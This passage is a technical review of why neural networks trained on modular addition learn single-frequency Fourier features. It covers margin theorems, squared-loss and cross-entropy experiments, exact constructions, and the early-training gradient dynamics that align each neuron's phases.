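For the magnitudes, let z_k be the sum of |û(k)|², |v̂(k)|² and |ŵ(k)|². Plancherel's theorem, which relates the size of a vector to the size of its Fourier coefficients, implies that for a neuron of norm one, the z_k sum to at most p/2 over the (p−1)/2 nonzero frequencies. For a given z_k, the product of the three magnitudes is at most (z_k/3)^(3/2), which it reaches when they are equal.

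The problem is now to divide a fixed total among the z_k so that the sum of z_k^(3/2) is as large as possible. Two equal shares give 2 × (1/2)^(3/2), or about 0.71, times the value that a single frequency gives, and n equal shares give 1/√n times that value. The best neuron therefore has all its power on one frequency, and substituting it into the formula gives γ*. For p = 71, the memorizing network loses margin because its neurons spread their power over 35 frequencies, and 1/√35 is about a sixth.

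Margin maximization favors a single frequency because the alignment functional multiplies three weights, while the norm constraint adds their squares. If the functional multiplied only two weights, any division among the frequencies would do equally well.

### Why every frequency appears

The best neuron can have any nonzero frequency, so a network whose neurons all share one frequency can also have the largest average class-weighted margin. Its true margin is lower, however, because its wrong logits differ. To complete the certificate pair, the proof needs a network of best neurons whose wrong logits are all equal and whose margin is the same on every pair. The construction with eight neurons for each frequency meets both conditions. Before rescaling, its right logit is (p−1)/2 and every wrong logit is −1/2. (Morwani and colleagues print 0 for the wrong logits, a slip that does not affect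 the proof.)

The certificate pair also restricts every other network that reaches γ*. Every inequality in the proof must hold with equality for such a network, so all its nonzero neurons are best neurons, its margin is γ* on every input pair, and its logits for the wrong answers are equal. A function of c that takes one value at the right answer and a single lower value everywhere else contains every nonzero frequency at equal strength. Only neurons of frequency k can produce frequency k in the logits, so the network must have neurons of every nonzero frequency.

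This argument also yields two facts that the theorem does not state. The cubed norms of the neurons add up to the same amount at each frequency, because all the frequencies in the spike are equally strong. The network's logits are also an exact multiple of the centered target, because each neuron's output vector w sums to zero.

### Where cross-entropy enters

The proof compares networks by their margins and never refers to a loss. Cross-entropy enters only through the theorem of Wei and colleagues.

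| Part of the explanation | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Training leads to the maximum margin | Exponential tail of the loss, vanishing L2,3 penalty, reaching the global minimum |
| All pairs and all wrong answers get equal weight | Symmetry of the complete table |
| Only matching frequencies contribute | Symmetry of the complete table |
| Many neurons can share the norm at no cost | L2,3 norm |
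| Each neuron has one frequency | Three weights multiplied together, under a limit on their squares |
| Every frequency occurs | Equal wrong logits at the maximum margin |

The alignment functional comes from the table and the form of the neurons. Training with another loss can therefore favor the same neurons if a larger value of the functional lowers that loss and something limits the size of the weights.

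### Trained networks

Morwani and colleagues tested the theorem on the complete table for p = 71. They trained networks with 500 neurons for 40,000 steps of gradient descent on cross-entropy. Because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, they doubled the step size ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2. The quadratic network had an L2,3 penalty, and a second network with ReLU neurons had an ordinary Euclidean penalty. Both penalties had strength 0.0001.

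In the quadratic network, the share of each neuron's input-weight power at its strongest frequency rose from scattered initial values to almost exactly 1. In the ReLU network, the neurons ended with shares of around 0.9. Both networks used every frequency, each in roughly the same number of neurons.

The quadratic network's normalized margin also approached γ*, and Edelman and colleagues report the same for p = 23. In these runs, gradient descent with a small fixed penalty came close to the theoretical optimum, although the theorem of Wei and colleagues does not guarantee that it will.

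The comparison between the two networks is less informative because they differ in both the type of neuron and the penalty. Edelman and colleagues suspect that the ReLU keeps the waves from being smooth. A calculation by He and colleagues supports this. For large p, the gradient on the input weights of a single-frequency ReLU neuron also contains odd multiples of that frequency, with strengths roughly proportional to the inverse square of the multiple.

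The extra frequencies do not seem to matter much to the network's answers. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with a square, without further training, the network still got every sum right. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that single-frequency ReLU neurons with random input phases, and output phases equal to their sum, give the right answer with a probability that tends to 1 as the width grows. This shows that waves are sufficient for a ReLU network, but not that they maximize its margin.

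### Sums of more than two numbers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers modulo p. Each neuron adds one weight for each number, raises the sum to the power k and multiplies the result by w. The network has order k + 1, so the matching norm is L2,k+1. With at least 2^(2k−2) (p−1) neurons, the maximum margin is

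2 k! / ((2k+2)^((k+1)/2) (p−1) p^((k−1)/2)),

which equals γ* when k = 2. The maximum-margin networks again have one frequency per neuron, use every frequency, and have output phases equal to the sum of the input phases.

Each additional number in the sum quadruples the required width, because expanding the cosine of a sum of k angles and the output angle gives 2^k products, and each product takes 2^(k−1) neurons. Li and colleagues note that a smaller width may be enough.

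The experiments used networks with k = 3, 4 and 5, p = 97, 47 and 23 respectively, and exactly the width in the theorem. After training, nearly all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency, and the neurons covered the frequencies almost evenly. The networks developed these predicted features even though they were trained on only half of the possible input combinations, a case the theorem does not cover.

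### Training outside the theorem's conditions

The theorem requires the complete table. If some pairs are missing, the averages over a and b no longer run over full cycles, so products of different frequencies may not cancel, and the best neuron may contain several frequencies. The margin on an incomplete table also does not constrain the network's outputs on the missing pairs, so the theorem does not explain generalization.

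Liu and Lu (2026) moved further from these conditions in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*. They trained ReLU networks with cross-entropy on half the table for p = 113, after replacing up to 80% of the training labels with wrong ones. After training, they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, identified from its output weights. Even with 80% wrong labels, the reduced networks were almost perfectly accurate on held-out pairs. In a network trained with 30% wrong labels, the phases also came close to satisfying θ_w = θ_u + θ_v.

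A maximum-margin network would have to reproduce the wrong labels too, and random errors break the symmetry that the proof relies on. Either a broader margin theorem covers such cases, or the waves have a cause that does not depend on the complete table.

The theorem's reliance on the L2,3 penalty is a further limitation. Lyu and Li's results for training without a penalty concern the Euclidean norm and guarantee only a KKT point. The theorem describes neither the KKT points nor the global maximum for that norm. He and colleagues call the L2,3 penalty non-standard and do not use it in their own analysis of quadratic networks. They prove that, starting from small random weights, cross-entropy alone can make one frequency dominate each neuron early in training.

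But training with cross-entropy on the complete table does not force every neuron into this form. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied a network with one ReLU neuron and no weight decay. From some starting weights, the neuron stops responding to any input and its weights freeze. From others, it responds to only one input pair and its weights grow without limit. In both cases, the power of the final weight direction can be spread equally across all the frequencies, so each has only 1/35 of it when p = 71. Random Gaussian initialization has a positive probability of producing starting weights that lead to a mixture of frequencies.

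This does not contradict the margin theorem, which requires at least 280 neurons for p = 71. A single neuron cannot solve the task, and the loss in these examples never approaches zero, so the implicit-bias theorems do not apply either. Both examples also depend on the ReLU being exactly zero for negative inputs, and Memana leaves open what happens with activations that are positive everywhere.

The theorem describes the maximum-margin solution but not when its structure forms, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out. They calculate that, in a maximum-margin network, 2/5 of the variation in the hidden activations depends only on a + b. The rest depends on a − b, 2a and 2b, which also appear when a neuron squares the sum of two waves. The theorem fixes the 2/5 share for the final solution, but a network could approach it before its logits become large or long afterwards.

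## Fourier features in networks trained with squared loss

The quadratic network from the margin theorem also develops Fourier features under squared loss. Experiments with squared loss have also removed other possible causes of these features, including weight decay, correct labels and the neural network itself.

### Plain gradient descent

Gromov trained the quadratic network on 49% of the addition table for p = 97, using full-batch gradient descent without weight decay, momentum or adaptive step sizes. The network first fitted the training pairs with weights that showed no periodic structure. Much later, it gave correct answers on the held-out pairs, and by then its weights were sinusoidal.

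In the trained neurons, the output phase was close to the sum of the two input phases, the condition θ_w = θ_u + θ_v that Morwani and colleagues later derived from the margin. Plain gradient descent also produced this pattern, but networks trained with AdamW met the condition more closely. The norms of the weights started to grow when the network began to generalize, so slowly shrinking weights cannot explain the waves in this run.

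The waves also depend on the task. Gromov's networks trained on a² + b² mod p learned weights that are waves in a² and b² instead of a and b.

Fourier features therefore don't require a loss with an exponential tail, weight decay, or an adaptive optimizer. Gromov's experiment does not show why the network learns them. Gradient descent can favor small weights even without a penalty on their size. It can also shape the neurons early in training. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, a quadratic network given inputs built from three waves learned the strongest wave first.

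### How random phases cancel the unwanted terms

Gromov also wrote down weights that solve the task. As before, α, β and γ stand for the angles 2πka/p, 2πkb/p and 2πkc/p. Each neuron has two random phases, φ and ψ, and the weights

u_a = cos(α + φ), v_b = cos(β + ψ), w_c = cos(γ + φ + ψ).

Squaring the sum of the input weights gives

(u_a + v_b)² = 1 + ½ cos(2α + 2φ) + ½ cos(2β + 2ψ) + cos(α + β + φ + ψ) + cos(α − β + φ − ψ).

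Multiplying by w_c turns these five terms into nine waves, because cos x cos y = ½ cos(x − y) + ½ cos(x + y).

| Angle of the wave | Strength | Phase that remains |
|---|---|---|
| α + β − γ | 1/2 | none |
| α + β + γ | 1/2 | 2φ + 2ψ |
| α − β − γ | 1/2 | −2ψ |
| α − β + γ | 1/2 | 2φ |
| 2α − γ | 1/4 | φ − ψ |
| 2α + γ | 1/4 | 3φ + ψ |
| 2β − γ | 1/4 | ψ − φ |
| 2β + γ | 1/4 | φ + 3ψ |
| γ | 1 | φ + ψ |

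The top row is the cosine score that peaks at the right answer. Its phases cancel exactly, so this term is the same for every neuron of a given frequency. In the other eight rows a random phase remains, so the contributions of different neurons largely cancel.

With N neurons spread evenly over the frequencies, the top row adds N/2 to the output for the right answer. The other eight rows together typically add about √N to the output for any answer. For 500 neurons, these amounts are 250 and about 22, a large enough difference to get nearly every sum right.

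Squared loss is a much stricter measure than accuracy because it counts the error on every wrong answer. If we scale the 500-neuron network so that the correct logit is about 1, each of the 97 logits has a random error with a mean square of 4/500. The loss per pair is then about 0.78, compared with 1 for a network that outputs only zeros. Reducing the loss to 0.01 through width alone would take about 39,000 neurons.

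Gromov found that trained networks reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the random-phase weights do. This is because their phases are not independent, and training can adjust them to improve the cancellation.

### Exact solutions with four or six neurons per frequency

The cancellation can be perfect with few neurons. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2025) gives an exact formula for the squared loss of the quadratic network on the complete table, using the centered target. The formula depends on the weights only through sums over the neurons, in which each term is a product of three Fourier coefficients from one neuron.

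For each nonzero frequency, one of these sums is the network's total alignment functional at that frequency, up to scaling. Raising this sum lowers the loss until the sum reaches its target of 1. The other sums measure unwanted waves, including those in the lower eight rows of the table. The loss is zero if every wanted sum equals 1 and every unwanted sum equals 0.

Tian builds such networks by combining smaller ones in two ways. The first places the neurons of two networks side by side, which adds their sums. The second pairs every neuron of one network with every neuron of the other and multiplies their Fourier coefficients to make a new neuron. This multiplies the sums, so an unwanted sum that is zero in either network is zero in the combined one. Two networks that each cancel only some of the unwanted waves can therefore produce one that cancels them all.

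Readers can check this against the table. Three neurons of the same frequency, with φ = ψ set to 0°, 120° and 240°, cancel every unwanted wave except 2α − γ and 2β − γ, because three equal waves spaced 120° apart sum to zero. The two exceptions don't cancel because their remaining phase is zero in all three neurons. A pair of neurons with φ = 0° in both, and ψ = 0° in one and 180° in the other, cancels those two waves but not all the others.

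For neurons like these, multiplying the coefficients adds the phases. Combining the trio with the pair gives six neurons, in which φ is 0°, 120° or 240° and ψ either equals φ or differs from it by 180°. All eight unwanted waves vanish. With six neurons for each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies, the network has 3(p−1) neurons, or 288 for p = 97, and its loss is exactly zero.

Four neurons per frequency are almost enough. Tian's four-neuron group cancels every unwanted wave except the one in the bottom row, which depends on c but not on a or b, and so adds a fixed bias toward some answers. A six-neuron group at one other frequency can cancel these biases for the whole network if its output weights contain small amounts of the other frequencies, but its neurons are then no longer pure Fourier features. This brings the network's total to 2p neurons.

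Trained networks closely match these constructions. Tian trained networks of 512 neurons on 90% of the table for p = 23, 71 and 127, using Adam with a weight decay of 0.00005. Every frequency ended up with a group of four or six active neurons. About 95% of these single-frequency groups factored into smaller pieces of the predicted form, with tiny errors. Four-neuron groups of the predicted form made up 47% of the matched groups for p = 23 and 83% for p = 127.

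A network can also reach zero loss without waves. Tian constructs one with p² neurons that memorizes the table and fits the centered target exactly. The 512-neuron networks were too small for this construction, which needs 529 neurons even for p = 23. Tian also trained a 1,024-neuron network for p = 23, which was large enough for it, but the network's frequencies again settled mostly into groups of four and six.

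Something other than a perfect fit must therefore favor Fourier features. Tian proves that if an exact solution is the product of a smaller exact solution and another network, a path of zero loss connects it to the smaller solution. Weight decay can then move the weights towards the smaller solution without raising the loss. No one has yet proved that such a path connects the memorizing network to a Fourier solution. The argument also doesn't explain why some equally exact combinations never appeared in training. These runs used both Adam and weight decay, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters, but they do show that squared loss, which has no exponential tail, can lead precisely to Fourier features.

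### Wrong labels, longer sums and multiplication

Many squared-loss studies measure how wavelike the weights are with the inverse participation ratio, or IPR. For a weight vector u it is

IPR = Σ_k |û(k)|⁴ / (Σ_k |û(k)|²)².

The IPR is 1/p when the power is equal at all p frequencies, and it rises as the power concentrates. A pure cosine has an IPR of 1 if k and p−k are counted as one frequency, and 1/2 if they are counted separately.

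Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained quadratic networks of 500 neurons with squared loss and AdamW. The training set was half the table for p = 97, with random labels on 35% of the pairs. Without weight decay, the networks fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, and still got almost every held-out pair right. Their neurons formed two clusters, one with high IPR and one with low IPR, where a neuron's IPR is the average over its u, v and w.

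To find out what each cluster did, Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time. Removing the lowest-IPR neurons first made the network fit fewer of the wrong labels, while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. Removing the highest-IPR neurons first lowered held-out accuracy, but the network kept fitting the wrong labels. The wavelike, high-IPR neurons thus carried the addition rule, and the low-IPR neurons stored the wrong labels.

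With little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons also helped cancel the unwanted waves left by the periodic neurons. Removing the low-IPR neurons therefore affected the loss in ways that did not show up in accuracy.

Weight decay shifted the balance between the clusters toward periodic neurons. At a strength of 5, the networks ignored some of the wrong labels. At 15, nearly all the neurons were periodic, and the networks gave the correct sum even for pairs whose training label was wrong. At 20, the networks learned the rule and then lost it as their weights shrank towards zero. Periodic neurons also formed without weight decay, and they formed without the complete, correctly labeled table that the margin theorem assumes. All these experiments used AdamW, so the optimizer could still have contributed.

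*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, extends Gromov's weights to sums of more than two numbers. Its neurons have the same form as those in the maximum-margin networks of Li and colleagues. For four numbers and p = 11, the group trained a network of 5,000 neurons on half of the 14,641 combinations, using squared loss, Adam and a weight decay of 5. The average IPR rose steadily, and most neurons ended up periodic. This is a less demanding test than p = 97, because p = 11 has only five distinct nonzero frequencies, so even random weights put a sizable share of their power on one of them.

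The same work also explains what happens with multiplication in place of addition. Every nonzero number mod p is a power of some fixed number g, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For p = 5 and g = 2, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying 3 by 4 means adding their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. Exponents wrap around at p−1 = 4, so 5 becomes 1 and the answer is 2¹ = 2.

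In networks trained on multiplication for p = 97, with the same loss and weight decay, the weights form waves when the numbers are sorted by exponent, but show no obvious waves when the numbers are in their usual order. Because the exponent order comes from multiplication, this suggests that the operation being learned determines the features. Both experiments used strong weight decay, so neither adds to the evidence that the features can form without it.

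The researchers also conjecture that ordinary networks trained with either squared loss or cross-entropy can learn any rule of the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)) mod p, where g₁, g₂ and h are arbitrary functions on the numbers mod p. Experiments support the conjecture, but no one has proved it.

### Learning features without a neural network

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) obtains related features without neurons or gradient descent on weights. Its method, the recursive feature machine, repeats two steps. The first is kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from that input's similarity to the training inputs. With squared loss and no penalty, the regression fits every training target exactly, and the fit can be found by solving a system of linear equations.

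The second step computes the derivative of every output of the fitted function with respect to each of the 2p input entries, for each training pair. It then multiplies these derivatives in pairs and averages the products over the data, which gives a 2p × 2p matrix called the average gradient outer product. Large entries in this matrix mark combinations of input entries that strongly affect the output. The method then returns to the first step, using the square root of the matrix to define a new measure of similarity.

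For p = 61, the training error was zero in every round. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. During those early rounds, the block of the matrix that links a to b was already becoming circulant, meaning that each row is a shifted copy of the row above, as in (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1). In some of the learned blocks, the rows shift in the opposite direction, and Mallinar and colleagues count these as circulant too.

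To track the change, they measured how much the entries vary along each wrapped diagonal, relative to the size of the block. This circulant deviation is zero for an exactly circulant block, and it fell close to zero by the end. They found the same structure in the input weights of quadratic networks trained on half the table with squared loss, AdamW and a weight decay of 1.

Circulant matrices are closely related to Fourier features because the discrete Fourier transform turns every circulant matrix into a diagonal one. Mallinar and colleagues prove that, on the complete table, kernel regression with a suitable circulant matrix for each answer performs modular subtraction through Fourier transforms, and the same argument covers addition. The theorem starts with these matrices given and does not show that the recursive method will find them.

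A circulant block is also weaker evidence than a high IPR, because it shows that the features treat all shifts of the inputs alike but not that any single feature has only one frequency. Even a set of neurons with arbitrary weights produces a circulant block if it contains every copy of each neuron shifted equally in both inputs. When Mallinar and colleagues gave an ordinary kernel method random circulant features, it generalized better than the recursive method did with its learned features. Treating all shifts alike therefore seems to be enough for learning the rule, so the single frequency in each neuron needs a separate explanation, perhaps the way a neuron multiplies its three weight vectors.

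The recursive feature machine learns circulant features without network weights, backpropagation, weight decay or a loss with an exponential tail, so none of these is necessary. Norm minimization may still be necessary, because each round of the method fits a kernel regression without a penalty, which picks the minimum-norm interpolant in the kernel's function space.

In some settings, the networks in the same study failed to generalize without regularization, which complicates the case against weight decay. Adding either weight decay or a penalty on the average gradient outer product was enough to make them generalize. Gromov's networks needed neither, so whether regularization is necessary depends on the rest of the setup. A network's failure to generalize without it does not show that regularization creates the features.

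### Experiments that change only the loss

Very few experiments change the loss and keep everything else the same. Gromov reports that the features do not depend on the loss or the optimizer, but the published phase measurements compare optimizers, not losses. Doshi and colleagues come closest to a controlled test in an appendix, where they replace squared loss with cross-entropy in their experiments on wrong labels.

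With enough regularization, cross-entropy gave results similar to those of squared loss. Some networks learned the rule and memorized the wrong labels, and others learned the rule and ignored them. But cross-entropy needed much more regularization than squared loss, and its networks ignored the wrong labels only within a narrow range of weight decay. It never produced the collapse that squared loss showed at very strong weight decay. This comparison uses accuracy and does not measure how periodic the neurons became under each loss.

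Comparisons between separate studies are less reliable, since the studies also differ in other ways.

| Study | Loss | Training method | Regularization | Share of table | Evidence for the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | Squared | Gradient descent | None | 49% | Periodic weights and their phases |
| Doshi and colleagues | Squared | AdamW | Weight decay 0 to 20 | 50%, with 35% of labels random | IPR of each neuron |
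| *Grokking Modular Polynomials* | Squared | Adam | Weight decay 5 | 50% | IPR of each neuron |
| Tian | Squared | Adam | Weight decay 0.00005 | 90% | Match with exact solutions |
| Mallinar and colleagues, kernel method | Squared | Exact regression, repeated | None | A random part | Circulant deviation |
| Liu and Lu | Cross-entropy | Mainly AdamW | Weight decay, usually 0.1 | 50%, with up to 80% of labels wrong | Strongest frequency in each neuron |

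In their study of wrong labels, Doshi and colleagues could largely separate the rule from the exceptions by removing neurons. When Liu and Lu, who also studied wrong labels, tried this on networks trained with cross-entropy, it helped much less than their frequency filter, which keeps every neuron. The rule and the exceptions were mixed within the same neurons. The difference in loss might explain this, but Liu and Lu also trained for 100 times as many steps and mainly used ReLU neurons, while Doshi and colleagues used quadratic ones.

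IPR values from different papers are also hard to compare, because their meaning depends on whether the calculation counts k and p−k together. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports averages of 0.43 and 0.53 for networks trained on modular addition with cross-entropy, which could indicate nearly pure waves or quite mixed ones.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the training method can matter when the loss stays the same. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on 60% of the table for p = 31, with cross-entropy as the standard loss, and varied the optimizer and the way each neuron receives its learning signal. One method replaced the backpropagated gradient with signals from a controller that steers the network's output towards the target. Every method that led to delayed generalization produced the same kind of Fourier computation, so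 backpropagation is not essential in these networks either.

However, the number of neurons that carried out the computation varied widely. By a measure based on their output weights, the standard method used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. Giving every neuron a learning signal of equal size raised this to 254, with similar training loss and margins. When two studies differ in both loss and optimizer, a difference in how many neurons carry the waves may therefore be unrelated to the loss.

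## The first-order gradient that both losses share

When training starts from small weights, every logit is close to zero, so both losses are approximately linear in the logits. The exponential tail of cross-entropy and the finite target of squared loss do not matter yet. On the addition table, their initial slopes are the same, apart from a constant that affects only squared loss with one-hot targets.

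### Both losses near zero output

Write f for the logits on one input pair, f̄ for their mean, and t for the centered target, which is 1 − 1/p at the right answer and −1/p at every other. For small f, cross-entropy is approximately

log p − ⟨f, t⟩ + ‖f − f̄‖² / (2p).

The inner product ⟨f, t⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It equals the correct answer's logit minus the mean of all p logits. In their modular-addition paper, He and colleagues derive the expansion up to this term and point out that lowering the loss at this stage amounts to raising an average margin. Carrying the expansion one step further gives the last term.

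Half the squared loss on the centered target is

½‖f − t‖² = ½(1 − 1/p) − ⟨f, t⟩ + ½‖f‖².

The first-order term is the same. (Halving the loss changes only the speed of training.) The second-order terms differ by a factor of p, and completing the square shows what this means. Up to a constant, the cross-entropy expansion equals

‖(f − f̄) − p t‖² / (2p),

so to second order, cross-entropy is a squared loss whose targets are p times larger. This is a derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem. For p = 97 the implied targets are 96 for the right answer and −1 for the others. They lie far outside the range where the expansion holds, so they don't predict the final logits.

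The expansion is accurate when the logits are small. For p = 5, with a logit of 0.08 for the correct answer and −0.02 for each wrong answer, it gives a cross-entropy of 1.53024, and the exact value is 1.53025. When the logits are ten times larger, it gives 0.889, and the exact value is 0.905.

The factor of p affects how long the shared term dominates. Suppose the logits are a multiple of the centered target, so that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by the same margin. The table shows the force that increases this margin for p = 97, as a percentage of the force at zero output.

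| Lead of the right answer | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 0 |
| 2.5 | 90% | −150% |
| 5 | 40% | −400% |

Under squared loss, growth along this direction ends before growth under cross-entropy has noticeably departed from its first-order behavior. The first-order analysis therefore covers a longer stretch of growth under cross-entropy, even though both losses start with the same gradient.

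The same agreement holds for any loss that is smooth at zero and treats all answers alike. When every logit is zero, the gradient of such a loss must be the same for all the wrong answers, so two numbers describe it, one for the right answer and one for the rest. It is therefore a multiple of the centered target plus a constant, so the agreement doesn't depend on cross-entropy's exponential tail.

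### One neuron on the complete table

For a single quadratic neuron, f is (u_a + v_b)² w. Summing ⟨f, t⟩ over all p² input pairs involves the same cancellations as the margin proof: the terms u_a² and v_b² drop out, and only matching frequencies survive. The result is

(2/p) × Σ_{k≠0} û(k) v̂(k) ŵ(−k),

which is 2/p times the alignment functional. First-order terms simply add across neurons, so early in training each neuron changes as if it were alone in the network.

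Both halves of this result are in the literature. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same research group, derives the functional from cross-entropy for any finite group and calls it an energy. For modular addition, this energy reduces to the formula above. *Alternating Gradient Flows* derives the functional from squared loss with centered targets and calls it a utility. For one-hot inputs, the largest utility of a neuron with norm one is √(2/(27p³)).

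Placing these beside the margin proof is a matter of matching conventions. All three rows below are averages over the p² pairs.

| What the neuron increases | Multiple of the alignment functional | Largest value at norm one | Value for p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order fall in cross-entropy | 2/p³ | √(2/27) / p^(3/2) | 0.0243 |
| First-order fall in half the squared loss, centered target | 2/p³ | √(2/27) / p^(3/2) | 0.0243 |
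| Class-weighted margin | 2/((p−1)p²) | √(2/27) / (√p (p−1)) | 0.0304 |

Multiplying the first two maxima by p/(p−1) gives exactly Morwani and colleagues' maximum margin γ*. The factor comes from leaving the correct logit out of the average, as in the margin proof.

The three functionals therefore rank neurons identically, so the neuron with the largest margin for its norm also lowers either loss fastest when the outputs are small. This equality is derived from the published formulas. It weakens the case that margin maximization causes the waves, because the shared gradient can give a neuron its single frequency and phase relation before any training pair has a meaningful margin. The other part of the margin theorem, that every frequency must appear because all the wrong logits are equal at the optimum, concerns the whole network and doesn't follow from one neuron's functional.

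### The extra pull from one-hot targets

With ordinary one-hot targets, the first-order term of squared loss is the correct logit without the mean subtracted. Each neuron's contribution then includes an extra term, equal to the mean of w times the average of (u_a + v_b)². This term grows when the neuron raises all p logits together.

A short derivation shows that, among neurons of norm one, the largest first-order fall in the loss comes from a neuron whose three weight vectors are all constant. This fall is 2√2, or about 2.8, times the fall from the best Fourier neuron. We would therefore expect a network with small initial weights to begin by learning to output 1/p for every answer.

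Under squared loss, once a neuron has learned the constant, the remaining error is exactly the centered target, and the pull toward the constant disappears. The functional for the other neurons is then the same as before, so learning the constant delays the waves without changing which waves are best. Cross-entropy has no such stage, because adding a constant to all the logits leaves the loss unchanged.

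### Alternating gradient flow

The first-order term describes how training begins. *Alternating Gradient Flows* extends this description to a whole training run under squared loss, for networks that start from small weights. It divides the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are still too small to affect the output. The residual is the target minus the output of the active neurons, and a dormant neuron's utility is the average inner product of its output with the residual. The method alternates between two steps.

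1. *Utility maximization.* Each dormant neuron turns towards higher utility, independently of the others, and grows at a rate set by its utility. The loss stays almost flat. The step ends when one neuron's norm reaches about 1.
2. *Cost minimization.* That neuron becomes active, and the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. Their new output changes the residual, and with it the utility of every neuron that is still dormant.

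The loss curve should therefore look like a staircase, with a plateau during each first step and a drop during each second one.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* tests this on an addition task with p = 20 and inputs that are not one-hot. The number 0 is represented by a fixed list of 20 values, which is the sum of three cosines with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and amplitudes 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The same list shifted by a places represents a, and the target is the list shifted by a + b places. A network of 18 quadratic neurons learned the frequencies in the order 1, 3, 5, and the neurons divided into groups by frequency, with varied phases within each group. The two-step method, run from the same starting weights, closely reproduced gradient descent.

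The theory also gives the loss at each plateau. In this example the loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56 after the first wave, 0.31 after the second and zero after the third. The largest utility at a frequency is proportional to the cube of that wave's strength. Each wave here is half as strong as the one before it, so its largest utility is only an eighth as large, which explains the long wait before each new drop.

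Fitting one wave exactly takes six neurons, as in the exact solutions Tian constructed. Once a group of neurons has fitted its frequency, the residual no longer contains that frequency, and a dormant neuron's utility loses the corresponding term, so learning the same wave would not increase its utility.

This account is weaker in two places. The analysis of modular addition assumes that a group of neurons becomes active together, although the method activates them one at a time. The proof that the method converges to true gradient flow as the starting weights shrink covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each output coefficient is a product of two weights. For quadratic networks, the evidence for convergence is numerical.

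When the frequencies differ in strength, a neuron with all its power on a weaker frequency is also at a local maximum of utility, contrary to the theorem on utility, which states that only the strongest frequency gives local maxima. If the neuron moves a small amount of power ε elsewhere, it loses utility in proportion to ε and gains only in proportion to ε^(3/2). Some neurons could therefore settle on a weaker frequency from the start. The strongest frequency still tends to come first, because neurons aligned with it grow fastest.

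One-hot inputs avoid this complication because a one-hot vector contains every frequency at the same strength. The maximum utility a neuron can reach is therefore the same for every frequency, so the frequency it learns depends on its starting weights.

### How a neuron comes to have one frequency

Randomly chosen weights contain all the frequencies at once. While the outputs are small, each frequency within each neuron follows its own equations. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives them for cross-entropy, and the equality of the functionals means that they hold for squared loss with centered targets as well. For one nonzero frequency of one neuron, without weight decay, they are

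dû/dt = C ŵ v̂*, dv̂/dt = C ŵ û*, dŵ/dt = C û v̂,

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. C is a positive constant, equal to 2/p² if the loss is an average over pairs.

These equations explain the phase relation in one line. Let q = û v̂ ŵ*, whose real part is this frequency's contribution to the alignment functional and whose angle is θ_u + θ_v − θ_w. Differentiating q gives

dq/dt = C (|v̂ŵ|² + |ûŵ|² + |ûv̂|²),

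which is real and never negative. The imaginary part of q stays fixed while its real part grows, so the angle shrinks towards zero and θ_w approaches θ_u + θ_v. The only exceptions are starting points where the angle is exactly 180°, which random initialization avoids with probability one.

In their modular-addition paper, He and colleagues study the same process in a quadratic network whose two inputs share one weight vector, trained with cross-entropy. Let α be the amplitude of a wave in the input weights, β its amplitude in the output weights, and D the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. For a loss summed over the complete table,

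- dα/dt = 2p α β cos D
- dβ/dt = p α² cos D
- dD/dt = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

The paper's main text has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the derivation gives a plus. A wave grows when it is well aligned, and aligns faster as it gets larger. A wave that starts more than 90° out of alignment shrinks until its phases have turned to within 90°, and then grows.

In an experiment with p = 23 and starting amplitudes of 0.02, He and colleagues saw the amplitudes stay nearly flat until the phases aligned at around step 4,000 and then rise steeply. They also followed all 11 frequencies within one randomly initialized neuron. Frequency 7, which started with the smallest misalignment, aligned first, and its amplitude grew far larger than the others.

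They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which each frequency's ticket is its starting amplitude and phase. They prove that if all the frequencies start with the same amplitude κ, then with high probability the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron in a time of order log p / (pκ). They studied unequal amplitudes only in simulations, where larger starting amplitudes and smaller misalignments both led to larger final waves.

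The equations above allow a rough comparison of the two advantages. Suppose that û, v̂ and ŵ have equal magnitude r and are already aligned. Then dr/dt = C r², and

1/r(t) = 1/r(0) − C t.

If the outputs stayed small, r would grow faster and faster and become infinite at time 1/(C r(0)). Misalignment delays this, and integrating the equations gives the following delays for frequencies with the same starting magnitude.

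| Starting misalignment | Time until takeoff, relative to perfect alignment |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 30° | 1.02 |
| 90° | 1.21 |
| 150° | 2.04 |

Takeoff time is inversely proportional to starting magnitude, so a frequency that is 90° out of alignment still takes off before a perfectly aligned one if it starts more than 21% larger. Randomly drawn weights often produce larger differences than that, so starting magnitude can easily outweigh phase outside the theorem's equal-amplitude case.

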